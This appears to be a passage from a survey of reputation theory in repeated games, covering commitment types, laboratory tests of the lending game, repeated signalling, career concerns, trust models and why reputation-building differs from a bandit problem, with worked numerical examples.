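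Real firms seem to keep reputations for a long time, and economists have looked for assumptions that would explain this. Wolitzky describes a result by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson in which the seller's type is occasionally redrawn, for example because the firm changes hands. If this happens with a probability of 1 per cent a week and the prior on the committed type is also 1 per cent, the seller has the same guarantee at any point in equilibrium as she would with an initial prior of 1 in 10,000. With the reviews above and δ = 0.999, this guarantee is 1.67. Liu and Skrzypacz assume instead that customers see only a limited number of past periods. A seller with a clean record then exploits her customers and slowly regains their trust afterwards, so her reputation moves in cycles.

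A reputation can be valuable even if customers are certain to learn the seller's type from another source. Mailath and Samuelson discuss a model by Wiseman and Hu in which customers see the seller's effort and also get an independent weekly report on whether she is committed. If the report is right 60 per cent of the time, a very patient seller is still guaranteed 1.77. At 70 per cent the guarantee falls to 1.02, and at 80 per cent the bound is useless. After many reports customers may be almost sure that she is ordinary. But if they therefore expect low effort, a week of high effort makes them think it much more likely that she is committed, and this can't happen many times before they start buying.

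### How often the seller must work hard

The seller can earn a payoff close to 2 without working hard every week. Li and Pei calculated how often she works hard when customers can see her past effort, weighting each week by its discount. For a very patient seller in the product-choice game, this frequency can be anywhere from one-third to 1, depending on the equilibrium.

The lower limit follows from two constraints. Customers buy only when the probability of high effort is at least one-half, and the seller must average at least 2, because she could get almost that by imitating the committed type. If she works hard half the time while customers buy, she averages 2.5 during those periods. She can do this two-thirds of the time and shirk for the remaining third, when customers refuse to buy and she gets 1. Her average is then 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 × 1 = 2, and she works hard one-third of the time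 overall. The harder part of the proof is constructing equilibria that come arbitrarily close to this limit.

Customers who demand more can therefore get more effort. If a subsidy for the standard product led them to buy the custom one only when the probability of high effort was at least 3/4, the minimum frequency would rise from one-third to three-fifths.

The same calculation implies that subsidising entrants can make an incumbent fight more often. In Li and Pei's version of the chain-store game, the owner fights by charging low prices, which reduce her profit even in towns where nobody enters. Suppose low prices halve her profit when the rival stays out, and he stays out if he expects them with a probability of at least 1/2. She must then charge them at least one-third of the time. A subsidy for entrants that raised the required probability to 0.9 would raise this minimum to 82 per cent.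 A slightly larger subsidy would make entry worthwhile even against low prices, and she would stop fighting altogether.

### Patient opponents

A customer who buys only once can simply choose what is best for him this week. A patient opponent also has to consider how the other player will react later, so he may not choose a best response even if he is sure what she is about to do. Mailath and Samuelson show this with a game adapted from Klaus Schmidt's work of 1993. With one payoff filled in, it looks like this (the row player's payoff comes first):

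| | Left | Centre | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | −7, 9 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

The row player's Stackelberg payoff is 10, because the column player's best response to Top is Left. The column player thinks the row player is ordinary with probability 0.8, committed to Top with probability 0.1, and a punisher with probability 0.1. The punisher plays Top as long as the column player alternates between Left and Right, but plays Bottom forever if he stops.

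In one equilibrium he alternates and she always plays Top, so he averages 9.5 and she averages 1.5. If he switched to Left for good, he would get 10 against an ordinary or committed player but at most 1 against a punisher. His expected payoff would be at most 9.1, so he keeps alternating. She can't reassure him by playing Top again, because a punisher would do the same. The choice of types is crucial here, though it hardly matters with short-run opponents.

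Schmidt proved that the Stackelberg guarantee still holds against a patient opponent if the Stackelberg action holds him to his *minmax payoff*, the lowest payoff that the other player can force on him. No later punishment could then leave him with less. In the chain-store game, fighting holds a rival to his minmax payoff of 0, which he can always get by staying out. An owner who faced the same patient rival every year could therefore deter him if she was much more patient than he was. In the product-choice game, a customer gets 3 when he buys from a hard-working seller, but she could hold him to 1 by shirking. Schmidt's theorem therefore doesn't guarantee her the Stackelberg payoff against a single patient customer.

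Noise can help in this case, although it erodes reputations in the long run. Wolitzky explains that if every signal is possible whatever the players do, the opponent sees how the long-run player reacts to all kinds of events and eventually learns her whole strategy, including whether she would punish him.

Even this result requires her to be much more patient than he is. In 1997, Cripps and Thomas studied a game between two equally patient players, who both get 1 if they both choose a certain action and 0 otherwise. Each player has a small probability of being committed to that action. Cripps and Thomas showed that in some equilibria both players still average close to 0, although their interests coincide completely. Patience makes a player willing to demonstrate her commitment for longer, but it also makes her opponent willing to hold out longer before he responds.

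### Borrowers and lenders in the laboratory

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested the 1982 theory with a lending game. One borrower met eight lenders in turn, and each lender knew how the borrower had treated the earlier ones. The experimenters gave some borrowers "honest" payoffs, which made repaying the better choice:

| | Lender | Ordinary borrower | Honest borrower |
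| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No loan | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Loan and repayment | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Loan and default | −100 | 150 | 0 |

In the sessions with these payoffs, lenders knew that 33 per cent of borrowers were honest. A lender should lend if he thinks the probability of repayment is above 11/14, or about 0.79. Working backwards, as in the chain-store game, shows that ordinary borrowers should repay every loan in the first three rounds and begin to default some of the time in the fourth.

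Once subjects had played the eight rounds many times, lenders usually lent in the early rounds and borrowers rarely defaulted, but most borrowers who got a loan in the last two rounds defaulted. Borrowers still repaid more often than the theory predicts and kept repaying until later in the game. Camerer and Weigelt concluded that lenders came to the laboratory with a "homemade" belief that 17 per cent of ordinary borrowers would behave honestly. This belief raises the prior from 0.33 to 0.44 and moves the first predicted defaults to the fifth round.

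Camerer and Weigelt got about the same figure in sessions with 10 per cent honest borrowers as in sessions with none. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because they estimated each figure from behaviour in a single round, as David Schmidt (1994) notes in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*. When Schmidt fitted several versions of the theory to all the data, the size of the correction differed between experimental designs.

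A stricter test is to change the payoffs and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, first used Camerer and Weigelt's payoffs and got similar results, then reduced what ordinary borrowers gained from defaulting. In the later rounds, lenders should lend just often enough to leave a borrower indifferent between repaying and defaulting. With the original payoffs, they should lend with probability 90/140, or 0.64. If defaulting paid 100 instead of 150, that would fall to 40/90, or 0.44. Lenders should therefore lend less often to borrowers who have less reason to cheat, and the borrowers should not change their behaviour. According to Schmidt, the data contradicted both predictions, and homemade beliefs cannot explain why.

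The evidence therefore supports the general idea of reputation-building better than it supports the exact equilibrium. Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *Behavioural Game Theory*, fitted the 1988 data with a simpler model without imagined honest types. Lenders in this model learn from past results without reasoning about types, and most borrowers realise this and repay to teach them to lend. The model correctly predicted 76 per cent of the choices not used to fit it. An equilibrium model with random errors predicted 72 per cent, but only by assuming that lenders took 91 per cent of ordinary borrowers for honest ones.

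Ochs and Neral's borrowers each faced a single lender for six rounds instead of a new one every round. In the standard equilibrium this makes no difference, but *Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building* reports that long-run opponents challenged reputation-builders significantly more often than short-run ones did, in both chain-store and buyer-seller experiments. The study's explanation is that a challenge reveals information about how the reputation-builder will behave. A long-run opponent can use this information himself, whereas a short-run one risks a loss by challenging and leaves the benefit to others.

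These experiments all have a known last round, so they don't test Fudenberg and Levine's bound, which applies to games without one. Heggedal and Knutsen (2025) say in *The Effect of Commitment Types in Repeated Games* that, to their knowledge, their experiment is the first to study the 1989 model in the laboratory. According to the AEA RCT Registry (2025), they have finished collecting data.

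## Reputation in repeated signalling games

The chain-store owner and the seller in the product-choice game both build a reputation by imitating a type who always plays the same way. Roddie (2008) notes in *Repeated Signalling and Reputation* that many economists find such types out of place in a theory of rational choice. *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2016) partly answers this objection by showing that any finitely repeated game with commitment types is strategically equivalent to one in which players are unsure only about each other's payoffs. *Reputation without Commitment*, another version of the paper, adds that some commitment types no longer have an equivalent if we exclude some payoffs as implausible. This raises the question of whether a reputation can arise when every type has ordinary payoffs and the types differ only in degree,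 like the workers in Spence's market.

### Doing just enough to separate

In Spence's market, the *Riley equilibrium* is the separating equilibrium that is best for the workers. The lowest type picks her favourite action, and each higher type picks her favourite among the actions that the type just below her would not copy. When there are two types, high types get 1 unit of education in this equilibrium.

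Suppose we add a top type, who produces 3 and for whom y units of education cost y/3. The middle type still gets 1 unit and keeps 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. She would copy the top type if 3 − y/2 were above 1.5, so the top type must get 3 units and keeps 3 − 1 = 2.

This calculation does not depend on each type's share of the market. Without a middle type, the top type would need only 2 units of education to separate from the lowest. Adding a middle type raises this to 3 units, even if that type makes up one worker in a million.

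### Separating again in every period

Roddie repeats a signalling game a fixed number of times. In each period the signaller and the respondent act simultaneously, so a buyer, for example, decides what to pay before seeing the quality. The signaller's type usually stays the same from one period to the next, but it can change. If types were fixed, buyers might need to identify a seller's type only once, and Roddie's partial analysis of this case suggests that all the signalling would happen in the first period.

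The *iterated Riley equilibrium* applies the Riley equilibrium to every period, starting from the last. Suppose a seller of type *t* likes to make lamps of quality *t*, and making a lamp of quality *a* costs her (*a* − *t*)². Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. A careless seller has *t* = 0 and a careful one has *t* = 0.4. Neither seller discounts future payoffs, and types change so rarely that we can ignore the changes in our calculations.

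- In the last period there is no later price to influence. The careless seller makes quality 0 and the careful one makes 0.4.
- One period earlier, a seller whom buyers take for careful can expect a price of 0.4 in the last period, and any other seller can expect 0. The careless seller would bear a cost of up to 0.4 to pass for careful, so she would copy any quality below √0.4, or 0.63. The careful seller therefore makes 0.63, which costs her only 0.05.
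- Two periods before the end, passing for careful brings a price of 0.63 in the next period. The careless seller would copy any quality below √0.63, so the careful one makes 0.80.

For each earlier period, we take another square root, and the careful seller's quality approaches 1. Buyers pay for what she will do next, so the harder she will have to work next period to prove her type, the more another seller gains by being mistaken for her now.

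Roddie proves that only this pattern survives an extension of the D1 test to repeated games. When buyers see an unexpected quality, they attribute it to the type of seller who would choose it after the smallest misjudgement of their response. They look only at the last period, because a change of type explains a change in quality better than a large mistake does. A careful seller who slips once therefore loses her reputation immediately but can recover it in the next period. If customers see effort and types never change, a seller who imitates a commitment type cannot recover her reputation after a slip.

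### The commitment action and the reputational standard

With two types, the careful seller's quality in the repeated game depends only on what the careless seller would copy. A careful seller with t = 0.4 produces quality 1, although she would choose 0.9 if she could commit publicly, since 0.9 maximises a − (a − 0.4)². A careful seller with t = 0.7 would also produce 1, although she would rather commit to 1.2.

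Roddie's main result concerns the limit with many closely spaced types, rare changes of type and a distant final period. The lowest type acts in her immediate interest. Every other type takes the action she would most like to commit to, as long as the lowest type would not want to copy it. If the lowest type would, the higher type does just enough to deter her.

In the lamp example, a seller of type t would like to commit to quality t + 0.5. The lowest type would be willing to commit to any quality up to 1, because a − a² is positive for a between 0 and 1.

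| Favourite quality | Best commitment | Quality in the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2 |

A seller who makes quality 1.5 shows that she is the type who makes 1.5, so buyers expect about the same next time. She can in effect commit to any quality that some type makes, but not to 0.5, because no type makes it and buyers assume that anyone who makes less than 1 is the lowest type. Roddie calls the threshold at 1 a *reputational standard* and suggests that such standards could explain norms that people either meet or fail. For instance, some workers would accept less pay for shorter hours, but they work from nine to five because leaving early would mark them as the laziest type.

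This result holds even if the seller is not very patient. At δ = 0.6 the standard falls to 0.6 and the higher types make t + 0.3. The respondent's patience makes no difference, whereas it caused serious problems for reputations based on commitment types. To get these results, Roddie has to assume that types and actions lie on a single scale and that the signaller's payoff is separable.

The standard also depends on the lowest type that buyers consider possible, however rare that type is. If the lowest type had t = 0.25 instead of 0, the standard would rise from 1 to 1.25, and a seller with t = 0.5 would have to meet it. It is hard to believe that one careless seller in a million would change the standard that much. Kreps and Sobel's example of long warranties for sound cars has the same weakness.

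### Inept firms

Roddie's sellers want to avoid being mistaken for worse ones, whereas the chain-store owner wants rivals to think she is tougher than she is. *Your Reputation Is Who You're Not, Not Who You'd Like To Be* (Mailath and Samuelson, 1998) builds a theory of reputation on the sellers' motive. In its model, a firm is either competent or inept, and an inept firm never makes an effort. Customers see only the quality of the product, which depends partly on luck, and pay what they expect it to be worth. From time to time, a new firm replaces the old one without customers noticing.

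Suppose a product is good with probability 0.8 after high effort and 0.2 after low effort, and a good product is worth 1. Customers expect competent firms to choose high effort. If they think a firm is competent with probability 0.5, one good product raises that to 0.8 and one bad product lowers it to 0.2. The next price is 0.68 or 0.32, so high effort raises the expected price by 0.22. If they think the firm is competent with probability 0.99, high effort raises the expected price by only 0.013.

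Without replacements, a successful firm would eventually find effort pointless. Customers would foresee this and stop paying more for a good name, so no firm would work to get one. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Reputation in Markets* that competent firms therefore never work in any pure-strategy equilibrium. If instead there is a 5 per cent chance each period that the firm's type is redrawn, with even odds of being competent, customers can never be more than 97.5 per cent sure that the firm is competent, and effort always raises the next price by at least 0.03 on average. If effort costs less than that, there is an equilibrium in which a sufficiently patient competent firm always works.

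In another equilibrium, competent firms never exert effort, so customers have no reason to pay them more than inept ones. Fudenberg and Levine's bound rules out such bad outcomes for a patient seller, but Mailath and Samuelson's model does not.

In Mailath and Samuelson's *Who Wants a Good Reputation?*, new firms compete to take over the name of a firm that leaves. According to Wolitzky, competent newcomers buy middling names and try to improve them, while inept ones buy either poor names or excellent ones, which they run down.

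Trying to look different from a bad type can also make conduct worse. Wolitzky describes a model by Ely and Välimäki in which a car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. A bad mechanic always replaces the engine. A good one wants what the customer wants, but customers see only which repairs the mechanic has made. They would stop coming after enough new engines, so a good mechanic who is one engine short of that point does a tune-up even if the car needs an engine. Customers foresee this and stop coming one engine earlier, and the same reasoning then applies to the engine before that. As the good mechanic becomes very patient, the payoff from honest work falls to zero in every Nash equilibrium, even if bad mechanics are rare.

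### Workers who do not know their own ability

In Holmström's *career-concerns* model of 1982, which Wolitzky also presents, a worker's output is the sum of her ability, her effort and luck. Neither she nor her employers know her ability. Each year they pay her a wage equal to the output they expect from her, based on her past results.

Suppose employers are as uncertain about a worker's ability as about one year's luck. An extra unit of output in her first year then raises their estimate of her ability by 1/2 in the second year, 1/3 in the third, 1/4 in the fourth, and so on. If effort a costs a²/2 and the discount factor δ is 0.9, she chooses an effort of 1.56 in the first year, 1.23 in the second and 0.53 in the tenth. The efficient level is 1, so she works too hard at first and too little later. Employers correctly anticipate her effort and allow for it, so their estimate of her ability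 is right on average. If she worked less than they expected, they would mistake the lower output for lower ability.

The worker exerts effort to improve the results from which employers estimate her ability. Her effort isn't a signal in Spence's sense, because she knows no more about her ability than they do and so can't reveal it through her choice of effort. If her ability never changes, she eventually stops exerting effort, as Mailath and Samuelson's firms do when their types are fixed. Unlike those firms, she does exert effort in the early years, because an able worker produces more even without effort, so she always benefits from looking able. If her ability drifts over time, employers never become certain of it and she never stops exerting effort.

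Wolitzky uses this model to argue that the distinction between imitating a good type and separating from a bad one no longer holds when there are more than two types, because a worker who raises her output looks both less like lower types and more like higher types.

### When every type is tempted to cheat

Roddie's careful seller likes making decent lamps and does so even in the last period. In *Trust and betrayals*, Pei (2021) studies sellers who would all rather cheat. Each period a new buyer decides whether to trust the seller. If he doesn't, both get 0. If he does, she gets 1 from low effort and 1 − θ from high effort, where θ is her cost of high effort, which only she knows. Suppose the buyer gains 1 from high effort and loses 1 from low effort. He then trusts her only if he thinks the probability of high effort is at least 1/2. The seller's cost is either 0.2 or 0.6.

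If she could commit to high effort half the time, she would get 0.9 with the low cost and 0.7 with the high one. If buyers knew her cost and she could not commit, she would get at most 0.8 with the low cost and 0.4 with the high one. Buyers trust her only when there is some chance that she will work, so working whenever they trust her must be one of her best strategies. That strategy earns her at most 1 − θ.

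Buyers' doubt about the seller's cost helps a high-cost seller but not a low-cost one, who has nobody better to imitate. Suppose buyers trust the low-cost seller a fraction x of the time, and she works half the time when trusted. She earns 0.9x, which cannot exceed 0.8, so x is at most 0.89. A high-cost seller who imitates her earns at most 0.7 × 0.89 = 0.62. Pei proves that this is the most a very patient high-cost seller can get, and that some equilibria come arbitrarily close to it. It is well above the 0.4 she would get if buyers knew her cost, but below her commitment payoff of 0.7. She falls short of 0.7 because the low-cost seller is also tempted to cheat, and buyers must sometimes refuse to trust the low-cost seller to limit what she earns from cheating. If the low cost were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the high-cost seller could get 0.69.

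To earn this much, a high-cost seller has to cheat many times without revealing her cost. In the equilibria Pei constructs, the low-cost seller also cheats occasionally, so low effort doesn't prove that the seller has a high cost. The high-cost seller works often enough to restore her reputation after cheating.

No type behaves like a commitment type who works half the time regardless of what has happened. If the low-cost seller were always indifferent between working and cheating, the high-cost seller, who saves more by cheating, would always cheat. Buyers would learn to expect this and stop trusting her, and she would earn almost nothing. In the working-paper version of *Trust and Betrayals*, Pei (2020) also calculates how a seller with a cost between 0.2 and 0.6 behaves when all types do as well as they can. She works 44 per cent of the time and cheats 44 per cent of the time, and buyers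 refuse to trust her the remaining 11 per cent.

These results describe the highest payoffs a seller can get in equilibrium. Pei's model also has equilibria in which every type of seller gets 0. Adding commitment types would not remove these equilibria, because the seller's effort stays hidden when a buyer refuses.

### When observers cannot see the reason for an action

Whether an action should improve a player's reputation can depend on circumstances that only the player knows. For example, a country may want its neighbours to believe that it will strike back if one of them attacks and will not strike otherwise. The neighbours can see how often it has struck, but not what its government knew each time. Luo and Wolitzky (2025), in *Marginal Reputation*, ask when a patient player can build a reputation for this kind of conditional strategy.

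In their deterrence game, a defender faces a new potential attacker in each period. Suppose her sensors raise an alarm with probability 0.9 if he attacks and 0.1 if he does not. She then strikes or holds back. Holding back earns her 1 if there was no alarm and 0.3 after an alarm. Striking earns her x if there was no alarm and 0 after an alarm. If she holds back, the attacker gets 1 if he was peaceful and 1.5 if he attacked. If she strikes, he gets −0.5 if he was peaceful and 0 if he attacked.

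If the defender strikes only after alarms, a potential attacker expects a payoff of 0.85 from peace and 0.15 from attacking. He therefore stays peaceful, and her average payoff is 0.9. She still strikes in 10 per cent of periods because of false alarms. A defender who struck at random in 10 per cent of periods would have the same record, but a potential attacker would expect 1.35 from attacking her.

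Luo and Wolitzky point out that observers can still work out which way of striking suits a defender. The table shows her peacetime payoffs from three ways of striking 10 per cent of the time.

| When she strikes | x = 0.3 | x = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only after alarms | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| At random | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Only when there is no alarm | 0.86 | 0.91 |

A strike lowers the defender's payoff by 0.3 after an alarm and by 1 − x otherwise. If x is 0.3, a defender who has to keep up a certain rate of strikes will save them for alarms. Observers who see the rate can therefore infer the strategy, and a small chance that she is committed to it is enough to guarantee a very patient defender a payoff of about 0.9 in every Nash equilibrium. If x is 0.8, she would rather strike when there is no alarm, which punishes peaceful neighbours and deters nobody. When commitment is very unlikely, she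 then gets only about 0.37, the same as if everyone attacked and she never struck.

A player's payoff is *supermodular* if she gains more, or loses less, by moving to a higher action when her private information is higher. A strategy is *monotone* if higher information never leads to a lower action. In the deterrence game with x = 0.3, we can count an alarm as higher information and a strike as the higher action. In general, when payoffs are strictly supermodular, a patient player secures her commitment payoff if her best commitment strategy is monotone. When observers think she is very probably not committed, she secures it only if that strategy is monotone.

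This is closely related to the *single-crossing condition* of static signalling, under which higher types find higher signals relatively easier to send, as able workers do with education in Spence's market. Spence's condition compares different people, and Luo and Wolitzky apply it to one person whose type changes from period to period. Suppose a detailed report takes a consultant 1/2 unit of effort in a good week and 1 unit in a bad week, and half her weeks are good. If clients see detailed reports half the time, they can infer that she writes them in her good weeks, even if they never find out which weeks those were. More generally, if a sender's type is redrawn independently every period and doesn't affect how much she likes the receiver's response, single crossing lets her secure the commitment payoff from any monotone strategy that observers think she may be committed to. In a different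 model, Pei found that signalling and reputation-building can conflict if the private information never changes and affects both players' payoffs.

Luo and Wolitzky's result does depend on commitment types, and on which ones observers consider possible. Suppose x is 0.3 and potential attackers think that some committed defenders strike only after alarms while others strike at random 10 per cent of the time. The argument about what suits an ordinary defender can't separate these two types, since neither responds to payoffs. If 80 per cent of committed defenders follow the alarms, the payoff guaranteed to a very patient defender falls from 0.9 to 0.63. If fewer than 42 per cent do, it falls to 0.1, which is less than she can get by never striking.

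## Why building a reputation is not a bandit problem

The defender in Luo and Wolitzky's game knows how potential attackers reason, and she times her strikes so that they draw conclusions that benefit her. A player with a bandit problem does not know what rewards her arms will give and has to learn by trying them. Both players may accept the same loss at first and differ only in what they do next.

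### One refusal, two reactions

A seller has the payoffs of the product-choice game and a discount factor δ of 0.75. A high-quality product earns her 2 if the customer accepts it and 0 if he refuses. A basic product earns her 1 for certain.

Suppose she thinks acceptances are independent draws with an unknown probability, and her belief about that probability is Beta(1, 1). By the index table, high quality is then worth 2 × 0.62 = 1.24 a week to her, so she tries it. A single refusal lowers this to 2 × 0.43 = 0.86, and she returns to the basic product for good.

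Suppose she knows that customers count good deliveries and will buy once they have seen two. Two refusals followed by steady sales give her an average of 2 × 0.75² = 1.125 a week, so she also starts with high quality. After the first refusal only one more remains, and continuing is worth 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. After the second it is worth 2. Once customers buy, she doesn't cheat if a bad delivery resets their count to zero. Cheating would earn her 3 once and then make her start again, for an average of 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1.125 = 1.59, which is less than the 2 she gets by keeping quality high.

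A refusal is bad news for the experimenter, but the reputation-builder expected it and is now closer to her goal. The two sellers behave the same way in the first week and differently in the second. If the experimenter is in a town where customers count deliveries, she gives up one delivery too early. She averages 0.75, less than if she had never tried, and concludes that the town has little interest in quality.

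The experimenter is sometimes more persistent than the reputation-builder. If customers wanted three good deliveries, building a reputation would be worth only 2 × 0.75³ = 0.84, and the reputation-builder would never start. The experimenter, who doesn't know how many deliveries customers want, would still make her single trial.

### Which condition fails

The index theorem allows an arm to change each time the seller plays it, so the fact that customers respond to her past actions does not by itself make the theorem fail. If customers count only good deliveries, high quality is an arm that pays 0, 0, 2, 2, 2 and so on, and its Gittins index is the 1.125 calculated above. The experimenter's mistake was to treat this arm as a series of independent draws.

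The theorem does fail if the count can change while the seller is doing something else. A reputation that fades or suffers when its owner neglects it is therefore a restless arm. Suppose the seller has made one good delivery, and someone offers her a single week's work for 1.6. The job's index is 1.6 and the index of high quality is now 1.5, so the index policy takes the job first. If customers remember her delivery, this is correct, since she averages 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.53. But if they want two good deliveries in a row, the week away erases the first one. She then averages 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.75 × 1.125 = 1.24, so she should turn the job down.

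The problem is deeper when customers reason about her instead of counting. Suppose they think one seller in ten is committed to high effort. If they expect ordinary sellers to shirk, a single good delivery convinces them that she is committed. Working is then worth 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 to an ordinary seller, so she works, contrary to what customers expected. Suppose instead that they expect an ordinary seller to make high effort each week with a probability just under one half. A good delivery then only doubles the probability that she is committed, and customers refuse three times before they buy. Working is now worth only 0.84 to an ordinary seller, so she shirks, which again contradicts their expectation.

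To calculate an arm's index, the seller needs to know how the arm responds to being played, or at least have a belief about this that doesn't depend on her own plan. When she is building a reputation, the response depends on what customers expect her to do, and in equilibrium this expectation has to match what she does. Her strategy and the arm's behaviour must therefore be worked out together.

### Patient but strategically myopic

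Fudenberg and He avoid this problem by assuming a large population and anonymous, random matching. A sender who teaches one of a million receivers to respond well to a signal will almost certainly never meet him again. The benefit goes to other senders, so she can rationally ignore it.

Agents who ignore their influence on others' later behaviour are *strategically myopic*, a notion that Fudenberg and He take from Fudenberg and Kreps (1993). A strategically myopic agent can still be patient. She may have a discount factor of 0.99 and experiment for years, but only to learn what others already do.

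The three-agent version of the In/Out game shows how much this matters, because there the same agents meet every period. The high type needed a δ of about 0.92 to keep trying In until she found that the receiver had switched to Up. If she instead understood how the receiver learns, and the low type stayed out, she would expect −2 today and 2 in every later period. That is a discounted average of 4δ − 2, or 1.6 at δ = 0.9. She would be willing to play In at any δ above one half, so she would need far less patience than when she has to discover the receiver's switch by trial and error.

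It would be odd for patient people to stay strategically myopic in such a small group. Fudenberg and He expect agents to believe that behaviour is constant while this is roughly true, and to drop the belief when they see a strong trend or a rapid cycle. Two refusals followed by a run of acceptances would be such a trend. But the experimenter with δ = 0.75 stops after the first refusal, so she never sees it.

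### Learning about a single opponent

If the seller faces the same customer every week, she can form beliefs about his whole plan, including how he will react to what she does. In Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 model of this *rational learning*, each player has a belief about the other's strategy for the entire repeated game, updates it by Bayes' rule and chooses a best response. The main condition is that no one rules out what actually happens. It holds, for example, if each player gives the other's true strategy any positive probability.

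Suppose the seller thinks that her customer either buys after two good deliveries, with probability p, or never buys. Two good deliveries will settle the question. They earn her nothing, and afterwards she gets 2 a week if he buys and otherwise returns to the basic product for 1. At δ = 0.75 this plan is worth

0.75² × (2p + 1 − p) = 0.5625 × (1 + p),

which exceeds 1 only if p is above 0.78. At δ = 0.95, she tries if p is above 0.11.

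This seller uses the same two deliveries to experiment and to build a reputation. Unlike the experimenter with the Beta belief, she learns nothing from the first refusal, because she expected it from either kind of customer. How she reacts to a refusal therefore depends on her patience and on which explanations she considered possible beforehand.

Kalai and Lehrer proved that players who learn in this way eventually forecast each other's behaviour almost perfectly, and that play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The relative-entropy argument for reputations gives the intuition. If the seller assigns the customer's true plan a probability of at least 1/10, the expected errors in her forecasts total at most log 10, or about 2.3, so they eventually become small.

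However, she learns to forecast only the results of the actions she actually takes. With δ = 0.75 and p = 0.5, she sells the basic product for ever. She correctly predicts that the customer will never order the better one, but never finds out that two good deliveries would have won him over. This is still Nash equilibrium behaviour, since it would be her best response to a customer who really did refuse for ever. Fudenberg and He note that this argument always works when there is one agent on each side. It fails in a large population, where different senders can hold beliefs about receivers that cannot all be true. Rational learning therefore leads to an equilibrium, but it may be the one that a seller with a reputation would have escaped.

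### Teaching customers who go by one example

A seller who understands how her customers form expectations has nothing left to learn and can focus on shaping those expectations. *Fooling Some of the People Some of the Time* (Mell, 2015) models customers who are much simpler than those in the standard theory. They collectively remember m of the seller's past actions. Each new customer hears about one of these actions, picked at random, and expects her to repeat it. After every sale, her latest action replaces a random one in the collective memory.

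With the payoffs of the product-choice game, high effort costs the seller 1 today, and a customer's trust is always worth 2 to her. If she works hard, the memory contains one more good action than if she shirks. That action has a chance of 1/m of being the one the next customer hears about, and the same chance of disappearing each week. The benefit is therefore

(2/m) × [δ + δ²(1 − 1/m) + δ³(1 − 1/m)² + …],

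which exceeds the cost if m is less than δ/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9 she works hard if people remember fewer than 9 of her actions, and at δ = 0.99 if they remember fewer than 99. At δ = 0.75 she is indifferent when they remember exactly 3. A longer memory weakens her incentive, because each action then counts for less. Mell finds the same effect for a wide range of payoffs.

With these payoffs, the seller's choice doesn't depend on her current reputation, because cheating gains her 1 whether or not the customer trusts her. Suppose that she gets 4 rather than 3 from cheating a trusting customer, that δ is 0.8 and that people remember three actions. She now works hard when at most one of the three is good and cheats when two or three are, so her reputation never settles. If cheating is instead more tempting when customers distrust her, a seller of intermediate patience protects a good reputation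 but doesn't repair a poor one, so her remembered actions end up either all good or all bad.

Mell also lets the seller hire a public-relations expert, who makes customers more likely to hear about her good actions. This makes a reputation easier to build, so some impatient sellers start to behave better. But patient sellers behave worse, because they now need fewer good actions to win the same trust.

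High and low effort change the same memory, so they are not separate arms, and the seller's problem has no index solution. Mell solves it by calculating the value of each possible state of the memory, which is possible because customers follow a fixed rule. If they wondered why she had behaved well recently, the problem would become circular again, as in the standard theory.

### When the seller is the arm

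So far the seller has been the one choosing. To the customer, she often resembles an arm, since he can learn about her only by buying. But she wants him to keep buying and knows that he is learning, so she may choose her actions to influence what he sees.

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows that a good agent's efforts to avoid a bad reputation can destroy trade altogether. In its example, a good mechanic does needless tune-ups to avoid looking like a bad mechanic, who always replaces the engine. Suppose half of all cars need a tune-up and half need a new engine. The right repair is worth 1 to both the motorist and a good mechanic, and the wrong one is worth −2 to both. Each motorist chooses only once whether to come, and gets 0 if he stays away.

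A motorist expects a payoff of 1 from hiring an honest mechanic and −0.5 from hiring a bad one, so he hires a mechanic as long as the odds that she is bad are at most 2 to 1. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 99. An honest mechanic replaces half of all engines and a bad one replaces them all, so each new engine doubles the odds. After seven in a row the odds are 128 to 99, and he still hires her. An eighth would raise them to 256 to 99, and he would not.

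Suppose that a good mechanic has replaced seven engines and the next car really needs one as well. If she replaces it, she gets 1 today and has no more customers. If she does a tune-up, she gets −2 today but proves that she is good, because a bad mechanic would never do one. Assume that motorists always hire a mechanic whom they know to be good. She then gets 1 for every later car, so she prefers the tune-up if

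−2(1 − δ) + δ > 1 − δ.

This holds whenever δ is above 0.75, so a patient mechanic does a tune-up on the eighth car whatever it needs. The motorist foresees this and expects −0.5 from a good mechanic too, so he stays away. The same reasoning applies to each earlier car, so even a mechanic who is good with 99 per cent probability never gets a customer.

She would do better if she were less patient. At δ = 0.7, she would rather replace the eighth engine and lose her business, so there is an equilibrium in which she is always honest. She then loses her customers only if the first eight cars all need new engines, which has probability 1/256, and she averages almost 1 per car. At δ = 0.8 she gets nothing. In the standard theory, by contrast, patience raises the payoff that a reputation guarantees.

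The standard guarantee relies on customers seeing the seller's effort even when they refuse her product, so she can keep showing it to them until they change their minds. The mechanic cannot do this, because a motorist who stays away learns nothing and leaves no evidence for the next motorist. In this respect the mechanic is like an arm that a player has abandoned, which produces no new information.

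The motorists' short-sightedness matters too. Suppose a single motorist with δ = 0.9 owns all the cars. After seven new engines he thinks that the mechanic is good with probability 0.44. He loses 0.5 on average by hiring her once more, but if she does a tune-up he can rely on her from then on. Hiring her is worth −0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.44 = 0.34 per car to him, so he does. Motorists who come only once won't accept a loss to get information that only later motorists can use. Ely and Välimäki find that the loss can be avoided if everyone has long-run objectives.

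### How general the problem is

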